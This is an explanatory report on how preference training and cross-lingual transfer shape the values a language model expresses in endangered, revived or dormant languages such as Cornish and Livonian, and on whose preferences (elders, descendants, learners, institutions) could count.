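# Whose values a language model learns for languages with few or no native speakers

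## Languages with few or no native speakers, and how models are trained on preferences

A large language model is a program that learns to write text and answer questions by training on very large amounts of existing writing. Developers then adjust it using people's judgements of which answers are better. Those judgements determine much of the finished chatbot's behaviour, including what it refuses to do and which of two acceptable phrasings it picks. Developers can hire as many judges for English as their budget allows, but some languages have only a few hundred possible judges, or thirty, or none.

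Cornish, the Celtic language of Cornwall in the far south-west of Britain, has a few hundred speakers. Couples cannot yet marry legally in Cornish, so a learner might naturally ask a chatbot for a short wedding blessing in the language. Cornwall Council's draft *Cornish Language Strategy 2026-2036* (2026) still lists legal marriage among the things to lobby for. To write the blessing, the chatbot has to choose whether to call on God, a Cornish saint, or nobody. It also has to choose between two words for "you", one for a single person on familiar terms and the other for several people or polite address. It has to choose a spelling too, because writers of Cornish have used more than one, and the Standard Written Form, which is meant to bring them together, dates only from 2008. If the chatbot writes a fluent blessing without mentioning these choices, the learner may not notice that it made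 any.

The public evidence suggests that people who have never heard Cornish shaped this answer by rating answers in English, and that their preferences carried over to Cornish. It is less likely that Cornish speakers rated answers like this one. The reasons depend on what "almost no speakers" means in different places and how developers use ratings to shape a model's behaviour.

### Who is left to judge an answer

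A native speaker learned the language at home as a small child. A new speaker learned a minority or revived language later, from classes, books or recordings. Speaker counts often combine the two, so they don't show how many speakers are native, which is what a developer looking for judges would most want to know.

The usual measure of endangerment is a scale from UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, which Issitt summarises in *Endangered Language* (2022). It runs from "vulnerable" languages, which most children still speak, to "critically endangered" ones, whose only speakers are elderly and seldom use them. In UNESCO's 2010 data, 576 of 2,474 listed languages were critically endangered. Elderly native speakers can still judge any sentence in their language, though there may be few of them and they may have no interest in chatbots. Kalamang, from an island in Indonesian Papua, has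 fewer than 200 speakers and is at least moving towards critical endangerment. Seke, from five villages in northern Nepal, has about 700, most of whom have moved to cities. Both figures come from *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* (The Dial, 2024) by Ross Perlin, a linguist who records Seke. Perlin doesn't give the speakers' ages, so neither language is a safe example of one that only elderly people still speak.

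A dormant language has no living native speakers, but a community regards it as its own. Livonian, a relative of Estonian from the coast of Latvia, is close to dormant. *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (Purason, Kuulmets and Fishel, 2024) reports that it has no native speakers and about 30 people able to communicate in it, along with an active community that got a Livonian Institute founded in 2018. Because those 30 people use it, Livonian could also be called revived, and the boundary between the two categories is not sharp. A language's community can be much larger than the number of people who speak it. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can feel strongly attached to a language that nobody speaks fluently, while technologists tend to define a language community by its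 ability to communicate. Under the technologists' definition, a dormant language has no community, so a developer would have nobody to consult.

Cornish was dormant before it was revived, and people now speak a form partly rebuilt from records. According to one history that Renkó-Michelsén cites, the last person with traditional knowledge of it was probably John Davey, who died in 1891, though another man could still recall some words and numerals in 1914. The revival began with Henry Jenner's handbook of 1904. Cornwall Council now counts around 500 people with advanced knowledge and "a handful of mother-tongue speakers", who must have learned it in households that spoke it because of the revival. Nearly everyone who could rate the wedding blessing is therefore a new speaker. Hebrew is an exception among revived languages because it has millions of native speakers, so conclusions about Cornish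 do not carry over to it.

The last case is an extinct language with no heritage community, meaning no people who descend from its speakers and claim it. Hittite, the language of a Bronze Age empire in what is now Turkey, has zero speakers. Some scholars read it, and they would be the only possible judges of a Hittite blessing. (Issitt uses "extinct" more broadly, for any language without known fluent speakers, which would sweep in dormant languages whose descendants care a great deal.)

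UNESCO lists both Cornish and Livonian as critically endangered, the same class as a language whose last dozen speakers learned it as children eighty years ago. The label therefore does not show whether a developer could ask native speakers, only learners, or only descendants who do not speak the language.

Te reo Māori, the Māori language of New Zealand, is endangered, but people speak it and schools teach it, so it is in none of these positions. It matters here because the argument over who should control a language's data is most developed in its case. Koc (2025), in *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation*, treats it as New Zealand's leading revival effort and names community control of data as one of its unsettled problems.

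### Three stages of training

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. The Livonian project is an example of the first two for a language with very little text.

In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with what came next and adjusts the model slightly. Over billions of sentences, the model learns grammar, vocabulary and many facts. Purason and colleagues began with Llama-2 7B, a mostly English model from Meta, and continued its training on Estonian, Finnish, Latvian, Russian and English before a later phase that added Livonian and two related languages. They had 2.6 million characters of Livonian, roughly four or five novels' worth and all in single sentences, compared with 32.6 billion characters of Estonian. Even though they used the Livonian text four times, it made up only about a third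 of one per cent of the material in the later phase.

In the second stage, imitation, developers collect requests with sample answers, and the model learns to produce similar answers. For Livonian, Purason and colleagues used 1,000 samples per dataset, machine-translated from an Estonian collection. They acknowledge that some of the translations were poor. No Livonian speaker wrote the replies, so the standard for a suitable reply, including how long and how deferential it should be, came from the Estonian collection.

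The third stage is learning from preferences, and the Livonian project stopped before it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) defines preference data as triplets of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these triplets to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the triplets.

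Both methods usually rest on the same assumption about how choices relate to scores, the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Say one draft of the wedding blessing calls on a saint and scores 2, and a secular draft scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. A rater should prefer the saint's blessing 73 times in 100. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it is about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

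In practice, developers start with the choices and look for scores that make those choices likely. DPO does the same, but defines an answer's score as a constant times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, divided by the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. Training raises the chosen answer's ratio relative to the rejected one's. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes training this way with more than 200,000 preference pairs.

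The formula has one score per answer and no term for who did the rating. Suppose 100 people compare the two blessings. Eighty are outside users who prefer the draft with the saint, and the other twenty are Cornish speakers who all prefer the secular draft. The best-fitting difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39, in favour of the saint. A hundred Cornish speakers who split 80 to 20 would give the same difference. Developers can work around this by fitting separate scores for each group, but only if they recorded the groups and have enough people in each.

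Some evidence suggests that pooling votes across languages hides large differences between them. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 comparisons in 116 languages from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. A single Bradley–Terry ranking fitted to all the votes gave the actual winner a probability of 70 per cent or more in only 10.3 per cent of cases. Votes agreed far better within a language. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but 52nd among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. A model may lose votes because it writes worse Arabic than English, so these differences don't necessarily reflect different values. Even so, the average vote may be a poor guide to preferences in a language that hardly anybody voted in.

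Pairwise data also limit what a rater can express. Visitors to Arena can mark both answers as bad, and Moondra and colleagues leave those votes out of their ranking. The omission may matter little in English, but in a language that models write badly, "both bad" could well be the most common honest verdict, and a Bradley–Terry score can't represent it. The candidate answers can also be too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 15,000 people in five countries with 21 leading models and found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the models' answers did. Choosing between such similar answers reveals little about what a rater would have wanted. A Cornish speaker offered two versions of the same English sentiment, for example, can only pick the better-spelled one.

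Developers can also have a language model compare answers in place of a human rater, or write a list of principles, called a "constitution", and have the model revise its own answers to fit. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that such methods move decisions away from the people who contribute data and towards whoever writes the instructions. Developers have an obvious reason to use a model as the judge for a language with thirty speakers, because the number of speakers doesn't limit how many judgments a model can make.

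### What "values" means

Here, "values" means only the dispositions that preference training shapes: what a model refuses, how it addresses people, what it treats as sacred, and which wording it favours. In the wedding blessing, these dispositions determine whether the model will write a religious text at all, which "you" it uses, whether it treats a saint's name with reverence or as decoration, and whose spelling it follows. Some of these are hardly moral questions, but spelling is included because raters reward one form over another just as they reward politeness, and in a small language the choice can favour one group of speakers over another.

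A model has such dispositions in every language it can write, whether or not anyone gave feedback in that language. For example, its answers in Livonian have a tone and a level of deference even though it was trained on no Livonian preference data.

The claim that a language itself contains values is a separate matter. Koc holds something like this view, writing that when languages are endangered, values and knowledge are lost that people cannot easily replace. Issitt gives both sides. Supporters of preservation point to words without a direct translation, such as Portuguese *saudade*, a deep nostalgic longing, and to Cherokee verb endings that show whether a thing is moving towards or away from the speaker. The linguist John McWhorter warns against confusing a language with a way of thinking, partly because the idea can encourage stereotypes about its speakers.

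The questions about training remain whoever is right. If Cornish carries a particular outlook in its words, a model might learn some of it from Cornish text in the first stage, but preferences gathered in English could still override it in the third. If Cornish carries no outlook, the blessing must still address the couple in some way. In either case, a model can write faultless Cornish that follows conventions of politeness no Cornish speaker chose.

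### The search for preference data

Searches up to early December 2026 found no preference dataset collected from speakers of a dormant or extinct language. They also found none for any revived language except Hebrew, and the Hebrew datasets they found were largely translations from English. The searches covered only published data, and a company could hold unpublished preference ratings for Cornish, for example. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about a French government website for collecting preferences, describes human preference data as scarce and largely non-public for many languages other than English.

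Preference data are thin even for much larger languages, which makes the gap easier to believe. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human judgements, covers 13 natural languages, all of them common. *IndoPref* (2025) collected preferences in Indonesian itself. Fluent native speakers wrote 522 prompts, several models answered them, and raters compared the answers without knowing which model had produced which. The paper describes Indonesian as underrepresented, even though it is a national language with a vast number of speakers.

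Irish has native speakers, state support and official status in the European Union, but McInerney, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Qomhrá*, found that the paired answers they needed for preference training did not exist. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro make 1,000 pairs by translating an English question and answer twice, once well and once badly, and compared the model's labels with the choices of one native speaker. Because both versions translate the same English answer, a model trained on these pairs can learn to prefer good Irish over bad, but it can learn almost nothing about what an Irish speaker would have wanted the answer to be.

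Hebrew has many native speakers who could be asked for their preferences, but the developers of two Hebrew models still translated preference data from English. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a model whose developers took 150,000 preference examples from an English-language collection and had their own model translate them. Half of the resulting data was in Hebrew and half in English. The developers also added a few thousand artificial pairs, some of them to stop the model from switching languages partway through a task. *Adapting LLMs to Hebrew* (2024) describes an earlier version, whose developers translated a different English collection and added pairs that were identical except for the language of the reply, so those pairs expressed a preference only about which language to use.

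Arena is the most likely place to find an exception. The site, then called LMArena, reported recent votes in over 100 languages, with slightly more than half of the votes in English (LMArena, 2025). Hebrew votes are very probably among them, and somebody may have tried a few prompts in Latin or Cornish. Such votes would still be hard to use because the published records don't identify voters, so researchers couldn't tell whether someone who voted on a Cornish answer knew the language.

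The closest thing to feedback from a community like the Livonian one is the survey at the end of Purason and colleagues' project. The researchers took 80 everyday prompts from real English conversations with chatbots, had fluent speakers translate them, and distributed the survey through social media and direct contact with speakers. Each participant saw an answer from one randomly chosen model and rated its helpfulness on a five-point scale, and also how natural it sounded. In Livonian, the project's own models were rated about as helpful as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and more natural. The paper does not give the number of raters, which must have been small because so few people speak the language. The survey shows that people in such a community will judge a model's answers if asked. But the researchers used the ratings only to compare finished models, not to train them. Participants also rated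 answers one at a time, so the survey produced no pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

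## What values a model brings to a language without preference data

If no Cornish speaker has rated a chatbot's answers, the tone, piety and form of address in a wedding blessing it writes in Cornish must come from other sources. Most of these traits probably come from ratings of English answers, because behaviour learned in one language tends to appear in others. Some may come from examples that developers translated from English. The rest comes from whatever text in the language has survived, which for many small languages is largely scripture. Researchers have tested the carry-over from English in some detail but have hardly tested how the surviving text affects a chatbot's values, so that part of the account relies more on inference.

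### Preferences learned in English

A reward model can score any text, even in a language that none of its raters spoke. Reward-model transfer relies on this. A developer trains the reward model on ratings in a language with plenty of raters, usually English, then uses it to score a chatbot's answers in another language, such as Turkish, without any ratings from Turkish speakers. The developer can show the user the highest-scoring of several answers, a method known as best-of-n, or use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce high-scoring answers more often.

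Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Reuse Your Rewards* and stated its assumption that a good English answer is still good after translation into Spanish. If so, a reward model built from a multilingual language model should recognise good answers in both languages. They think this assumption is easy to satisfy, but they concede in a footnote that people's judgements may differ more across languages when a task depends on culture. Their main task, summarising documents, does not depend much on culture.

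The tests covered summaries in six languages (English, German, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese) and open-ended chat in English, Russian and Spanish. The win rate was how often a judge preferred an answer produced with the reward model's help to an ordinary answer from the same chatbot, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement. Larger language models did most of the judging, but for some language pairs people who described themselves as native or advanced speakers judged 100 or 250 examples. In the best case, those speakers preferred the answers produced with the reward model's help more than 70 per cent of the time.

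A reward model trained in a different language sometimes gave better results than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a same-language reward model picks up accidental preferences for particular words, which the chatbot then learns to exploit. A chatbot writing in Spanish can't easily exploit a preference for particular English words.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) assembled 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a reward model on each version. They then tested how often the models picked the better of two answers. In all four languages, the English-trained model did better on average than the model trained on translated data in that language. In Korean, for example, it scored 71.6 per cent against 67.3 when both reward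 models started from Llama.

But the Korean training pairs and the test questions were both translated from English. The experiment therefore compared English preferences in English with English preferences in machine-translated Korean, and included no Korean speakers' preferences. The averages also obscure a split in the Chinese results, where the English-trained Llama model did 26.7 percentage points better on reasoning questions and 14 points worse on ordinary chat. Chat did not suffer in the other three languages, so this one result is not enough to conclude that Chinese and English speakers want a model to chat differently. Still, much of the average advantage came from mathematics and programming, where nobody expects Chinese and English speakers to want different answers.

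Later work did without a separate reward model, because a chatbot trained by DPO already contains a score for each answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used that score in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*. They translated 3,000 English prompts into other languages, mainly Spanish, Russian, German and French, and had an English-trained chatbot answer each one ten times. To score a Russian answer, they placed it after the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to reply in Russian. For each prompt, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, then trained the chatbot on these preference pairs. After two rounds, its win rate had improved by 12.72 per cent on average.

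The English preferences in that experiment came from UltraFeedback, a collection rated by AI systems, so the Russian answers reflected a language model's preferences in English prose.

In all three projects, "better" means that a person or a machine judge preferred the answer. This measures quality, but not whether the preferred answer was faithful to the values of the people who speak the language, because both answers could fail to reflect those values.

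The evidence also gets thinner as languages get smaller. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with nine base models, found strong transfer between languages in general but less into lower-resource ones such as Swahili and Telugu, which each have tens of millions of speakers. Data in the language itself helped more there. The study concerns reasoning, and preferences may transfer differently. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) suggests that Luxembourgish may benefit from transfer about as much as a small language can in practice, since it resembles large neighbouring languages and its speakers live among several of them. Even for Luxembourgish, the paper calls transfer "powerful, but not self-sufficient". The nearest relatives of Cornish are Breton and Welsh, which are small themselves, so transfer into Cornish ought to be weaker,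 though that is an inference.

### Scores in a language the reward model barely handles

Weak transfer shows up as a small gap between a reward model's scores for two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.0 gives 88 per cent confidence that the higher-scoring answer is better, and a gap of 0.2 gives 55 per cent. Suppose a reward model scores a respectful blessing 2.0 higher than a flippant one in English but only 0.2 higher in Cornish, because it barely distinguishes the Cornish words. The English raters' preference for respect would then have little effect on the Cornish answers.

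Yang and colleagues' method would hide this because it keeps only which answer scored highest and which scored lowest. A pair whose scores differ by 0.2 looks the same in the training data as a pair whose scores differ by 2.0.

The gap between two scores can also favour the wrong answer. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) translated a request for lessons in hotwiring cars, along with a safe and an unsafe answer, into Hindi and into Bodo, a language of north-eastern India with more than a million speakers. A safety reward model built on Llama scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi. In Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 against −3.64. By the same formula, that difference of 1.19 amounts to 77 per cent confidence in the wrong answer.

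In larger tests, which used translated questions from the same safety collection, this reward model picked the preferred answer 54 per cent of the time in Bodo, 48 per cent in Manipuri and 44 per cent in Santali. Guessing would be right half the time. In Odia, which has far more speakers, the model scored 63 per cent. Ghosal and colleagues raised accuracy to 64 per cent in Bodo and 68 per cent in Santali by placing well-chosen examples from larger Indian languages before each question. But the Bodo and Santali questions were translated from English collections, so the higher scores measure closer agreement with English preferences and add no evidence about what Bodo speakers prefer.

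Scores for Livonian are likely to be at least as poor, because there is so little text to learn from. A chatbot would presumably keep the dispositions it had learned in other languages, with no reliable Livonian scores to correct them.

### Translated examples

Developers can also translate preference data, as they did for the two Hebrew models, or translate sample answers for the model to imitate, as the Livonian project did. Either way, the model learns the choices of whoever produced the original data, along with the translator's mistakes.

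For preference data, translation and transfer seem to work about equally well. Across 30 pairs of languages, Wu and colleagues found average win rates of 57.5 per cent for reward models trained on translated ratings and 58.8 per cent for transferred ones. Translating the samples that a model imitates did more damage, partly because of translation errors and partly because of differences in style. The samples in one language might be news summaries and those in another summaries of how-to articles, so a model that imitates translated samples learns the other language's style of summary.

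Translating in the other direction worked less well. When Yang and colleagues translated answers into English before scoring them, the resulting preferences agreed with those of GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, only 46 to 48 per cent of the time in Spanish, Russian, German and French. Scoring the untranslated answers after English prompts gave 61 to 69 per cent agreement. Translation probably loses more in Cornish, which is much less well documented than those languages.

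Even with better translation, an English preference pair also can't contain a choice that English doesn't offer. English has one everyday "you", so a program that translates two English blessings into Cornish has to pick a form of address, and it will most likely pick the same one for both. If the chosen and rejected blessings use the same form, the model can't learn from comparing them which form suits a wedding. If the model is also trained to imitate these translations, it learns whichever form the translation program habitually uses.

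The Swiss model Apertus is a useful case because its developers published the training data and methods. *Apertus* (2025) describes an unusual effort to support Romansh, a national language of Switzerland with about 60,000 speakers. The developers prepared 46,923 training examples in six written varieties, in which the model translates dictionary entries and sentences or identifies the variety of a passage. These tasks teach the model Romansh vocabulary and how to distinguish between the varieties, but they contain almost nothing about how a Romansh speaker would like a question answered.

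For the preference stage, Apertus's developers took most of their prompts from an existing collection, the OLMo 2 preference mix. Apertus itself wrote candidate answers, as did Llama models from Meta and Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An existing reward model scored the answers to 380,537 prompts. For another 72,698 prompts, on ideologically controversial matters, a machine judge checked the answers against the Swiss AI Charter, a published statement of principles. A Romansh speaker who dislikes the tone of a reply can at least read the charter and object to it, which most chatbots don't allow. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate charter stage for the newer version, but only the smaller of its two models went through it.

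### Scripture, official records and outsiders' notes

A model can write Romansh or Cornish only because it trained on text in the language, which somebody wrote for a purpose. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a collection of web text covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70 per cent of them, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, and an inspection of over 500 languages found many with almost nothing else. Some of this may reflect how the developers searched, because the program that sorted web pages by language was trained on scripture for many of these languages and may well recognise a gospel more readily than a forum post. But text is also scarce, and many of the smaller collections hold fewer than 20 documents.

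The Wikipedia part of the data can also be mislabelled. In *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022) found 25,222 names labelled as Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of the Canadian Arctic, in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Only 429 were in the official Inuktitut syllabic script, and 97 per cent were identical to the English names. They suspect that automated programs had copied the labels across. A developer who used those labels as Inuktitut training data would be training mostly on English.

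Scripture is often written in good, careful language, but it raises a different problem. Missionary organisations translated it to spread a faith, and Lignos and colleagues warn that it may not match speakers' norms where most of them follow another religion. They add that many such sources served as tools of colonisation. They also cite an experiment with Twi, a language of Ghana, in which researchers trained a model on text from the Jehovah's Witnesses website and had it fill in missing words. The sentences were grammatical, but the model frequently supplied biblical names, even though the website covers many everyday subjects as well as doctrine.

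By contrast, *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) found only a little bias in the output of speech recognition models trained on readings of the New Testament. This is reassuring about transcription, but it doesn't settle much about chatbots. A speech recogniser has to write down what somebody said, so it has far fewer opportunities to add piety than a chatbot composing a blessing.

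Scripture can also influence a model through the translation programs used to produce its training examples. These programs learn from texts available in both languages, and *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) notes that for many languages the only such texts are religious. Several earlier projects then tested their programs on other Bible passages, which shows little about how well they translate other subjects. A developer who uses such a program to translate English chat into a small language may get text that keeps English manners but uses biblical vocabulary.

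The surviving text that isn't religious is often official. Lignos and colleagues note that Inuktitut has a substantial amount of government text with English translations but few labelled datasets for other purposes. The training data for a model built on this government text will contain far more formal procedure than family conversation.

Recordings could fill some of these gaps. *Large language models for small languages*, from PARADISEC, an archive that digitises recordings of small languages, describes scriptural translations as valuable but short of local cultural content. The archive holds traditions, histories and life stories that outside researchers recorded, some of which nobody may have played since. These recordings are closer than the translations to how people spoke, but the researchers usually decided whom to record and what to ask about.

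New recordings also have sponsors. PARADISEC's team worked with an Australian government agency to record speech in three Pacific creoles. The agency wanted tools for humanitarian missions, so the speakers talked about disasters. A translation program for Bislama, one of the three, was trained on about 6,500 sentences from these recordings. It is reportedly very good, and Vanuatu's government may use it for official paperwork, but a chatbot trained only on those sentences would be much better at discussing cyclones in Bislama than weddings.

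Most surviving medieval Cornish literature is religious verse and drama, so a blessing that a model writes in Cornish would tend to be devout. Whether that tendency survives training on English preferences depends partly on what those preferences favour.

### Whose preferences the source data contain

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the survey of 15,000 people in five countries, gives the clearest evidence of which values today's models favour. Its researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts and, for most of them, answers that differed along one of two World Values Survey dimensions. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Participants chose the answers they preferred, and 21 models wrote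 their own answers to the same prompts.

In English, all 21 models scored in the secular, self-expressive corner, and only 41 per cent of people had preference scores in the same range. The researchers set that range by taking the lowest model score on each dimension, then counted the people who scored at least as high on both. The other 59 per cent leaned further towards tradition or towards security than any model did. The 41 per cent isn't the share of individual answers that people liked, which could be higher.

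Models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some of them shifted towards traditional and survival values. So the language of the conversation has some effect, possibly through the text the models learned it from. If a model is asked for a Cornish blessing, the old religious texts might lead it to mention God and the preference training might lead it to write a tasteful secular wish, but nobody has measured which influence is stronger.

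The models can write the traditional answer. When the researchers sampled four answers in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional one. When they asked a model to produce four answers with diverse values all at once, 60 per cent of the sets did. In one of their examples, a user writes about struggling with a loss. If every candidate answer is secular, the reward model never learns that some raters wanted spiritual comfort, and this omission carries over to any language that uses the same reward model.

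More evidence comes from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbots' answers and gave details of their backgrounds. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, examined the internal numbers a model computes when processing preferred and rejected answers. On standard preference collections, the averages for the two kinds of answer differed even before preference training, and training widened the gap by up to 40 per cent. On PRISM the averages also differed at first, but training greatly narrowed the gap or eliminated it.

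Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that such models make poor judges for groups outside the mainstream. This seems plausible, but a difference in internal averages is only indirect evidence of how well a model would choose between two answers.

They also reduced the human labelling needed to teach a model new preferences by training a simple classifier on 500 labelled pairs and using it to label up to 50,000 more. Thirty Livonian speakers could label 500 pairs if each labelled about 17. But the training experiments used standard preference datasets, so whether the method would work in Livonian is unknown.

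*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a general-purpose reward model agreed with PRISM participants in seven countries about which answer was better. The model agreed 58.6 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 51.6 per cent in Mexico to 64.1 per cent in South Africa. After further training on each country's own preferences, the average rose to 63.4 per cent.

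Two human raters agree only about 63 per cent of the time in one widely used English collection, so the general model was already predicting people's preferences to some extent, even though these numbers look low. The New Zealand sample, where agreement was 56.6 per cent, doesn't isolate Māori preferences, let alone those of te reo Māori speakers.

Oh and colleagues' steering method trains mostly on pairs where a country's participants disagree with the general model, but it gives less weight to the strongest disagreements, which they suspect are errors or skewed opinions. This is reasonable for noisy data from a whole country, but it could seriously misrepresent a smaller community by discounting its most important preference if outsiders strongly reject it, such as a rule that a chatbot shouldn't answer certain questions at all.

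### Where imported values do little harm

A reasonable objection is that all this matters little in practice, because people share many values. Cornish speakers want correct arithmetic and honest answers as much as anyone does, and a model can learn to give both from English ratings. The experiments partly support this objection. In Oh and colleagues' data, the general reward model already matched between half and two thirds of each country's choices. The developers of Apertus separated prompts that have a single correct answer whatever one's ideology from those that don't. Even after they added extra controversial prompts, about 84 per cent were uncontroversial.

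*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, machine-translated into 107 languages. It compared their answers with about 40 million human judgements from an earlier online experiment. Very few models matched human preferences well overall, but the match was not clearly worse in minor languages than in major ones.

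So models may not do worse in small languages, at least on this kind of question. But these dilemmas cover matters such as age, sex, social status and the number of lives at stake, not prayer or forms of address. The human judgements were also grouped by country, so a similar test in Cornish would mostly measure agreement with people in Britain, very few of whom speak Cornish.

Training on local judgements can still make a model much better at questions about values, at least by the standards of the people who gave those judgements. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, used questions about values from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, some with answers from local people. After training on local judgements, a Llama model's score rose from 0.50 to 0.785 on the Chinese questions, from 0.66 to 0.715 on the Indonesian and from 0.76 to 0.916 on the Sri Lankan.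 The comparison is rough, because the earlier scores seem to come from far fewer questions (the Sri Lankan score, 0.756 before rounding, is 31 out of 41), and changes to the format of the Sri Lankan task account for some of the gain. Still, the Sri Lankan training set had only 203 original questions, which is encouraging for languages with few speakers.

This suggests that the objection holds for requests where people would agree on a good answer once they understood it. Examples include sums, computer code, first aid, a summary of a council notice and a refusal to explain car theft. Even then, the reward model has to work in the language. Bodo speakers presumably object to car theft as much as English speakers do, but the reward model still scored the unsafe answer higher.

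The objection fails where people care mainly about the manner of an answer, or where communities disagree about what a good answer is. Examples include the wedding blessing, condolences, letters to an elder, and accounts of how a people lost its land or its language. It isn't always easy to tell which requests are of this kind. The Apertus developers also had volunteers label some of the prompts as controversial or uncontroversial, and the volunteers were unanimous on only 52 per cent of them.

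Some communities, for example, allow certain stories to be told only by certain people or only in winter. A chatbot that told such a story in full would be following its English training, because the request looks like an ordinary request for information and raters of English answers usually reward a full and helpful reply. A rater who didn't know the rule would have no reason to prefer a refusal.

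## Whose values could count: elders, descendants, learners and outside users

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to translate a restricted ceremonial text in a small language. A scholar published the text a century ago, so the model was probably trained on it. An elder may want the model to decline. A descendant with no living teacher may badly want to read it, and a hobbyist on another continent may be curious. A better reward model could predict what each of them prefers, but the developer would still have to decide whose preference to follow.

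Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides that decision into three parts: standing (who has a say), measurement (how the developer finds out what those people think), and aggregation (how the developer combines their views). Baum argues that developers have to settle all three at the start, because any process for settling them needs a first set of participants. When women first got the vote in the United States, for example, men voted to give it to them. Standing is separate from competence, which is a rater's ability to understand an answer and tell whether it is well formed.

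### The living claimants

The remaining elders grew up with the language and may know things that perhaps nobody has written down, such as which stories are meant for winter and how a bride should address her grandmother. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i about checking AI output on Hawaiian culture. One participant would not trust an interpretation of a proverb without knowing who had taught the person interpreting it. Such a chain of teachers often leads back to elders.

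But three surviving elders may be two sisters and a cousin from the same village, and not all speakers of the language shared that village's customs. The elders' preferences may also reflect how others treated the language. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) notes that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, including oppressive ones. An elder whose teachers beat her for speaking the language might sincerely tell a developer that the chatbot should answer in English.

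Many descendants don't speak the language because a government or a school suppressed it. If a developer accepts only raters who are competent in the language, it excludes these descendants because of that suppression. They also have interests that don't depend on speaking the language. For example, a chatbot that explains in English how their people lost the language is describing their family. But they can't check an answer written in the language, and ancestry doesn't guarantee that someone knows the customs or cares about them. There may be thousands of descendants, many of whom rarely think about the language.

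New speakers are the most likely to use a Cornish chatbot every week. Some raise children in Cornish, and those children could pick up a model's odd phrasing. Excluding new speakers would leave almost nobody to ask about the values a Cornish model should have.

Where native speakers survive, new speakers may want something different from them. *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (Davis, 2026), a survey by a computer scientist who says he is no expert in the field, relays several cases from the linguist Suzanne Romaine. Older Breton speakers in rural Brittany use many French words, but their syntax is less French. People who learned Breton at university or in evening classes tend to use fewer French words but more French syntax. In one conversation, an older woman used the French place name *Cornouaille* and a student supplied the Breton *Kernev*, in an accent that made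 it sound more French than the woman's French. A chatbot trained on that student's ratings might correct older speakers in the same way.

Romaine describes something similar in Galicia, in north-western Spain, where rural speakers found the new standard Galician on television bookish and foreign. Breton and Galician both have far more native speakers than the languages this report covers. Cornish has no unbroken line of native speakers for learners to displace, so the objection is much weaker there.

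Language institutions, such as a language board or a tribal language office, can negotiate a position, publish it and revise it. Revision matters because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, preference data record people's norms at a single moment, and the model keeps following them as those norms change. Norms among speakers of a revived language could change quickly as the first children to learn it at home grow up.

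An institution may not represent the people it speaks for. When a unified written form of Romansh appeared in 1982, speakers of the smaller varieties were hostile to it. Cornish revivalists formed rival factions, each with its own version of the language. Even people who agree that "the community" should be in charge may disagree about what that means. In one of Zhao and colleagues' workshops, participants wanted state education officials to oversee the checking tool. In another they wanted no government involvement, and in a third they were interested in leaving it to each school.

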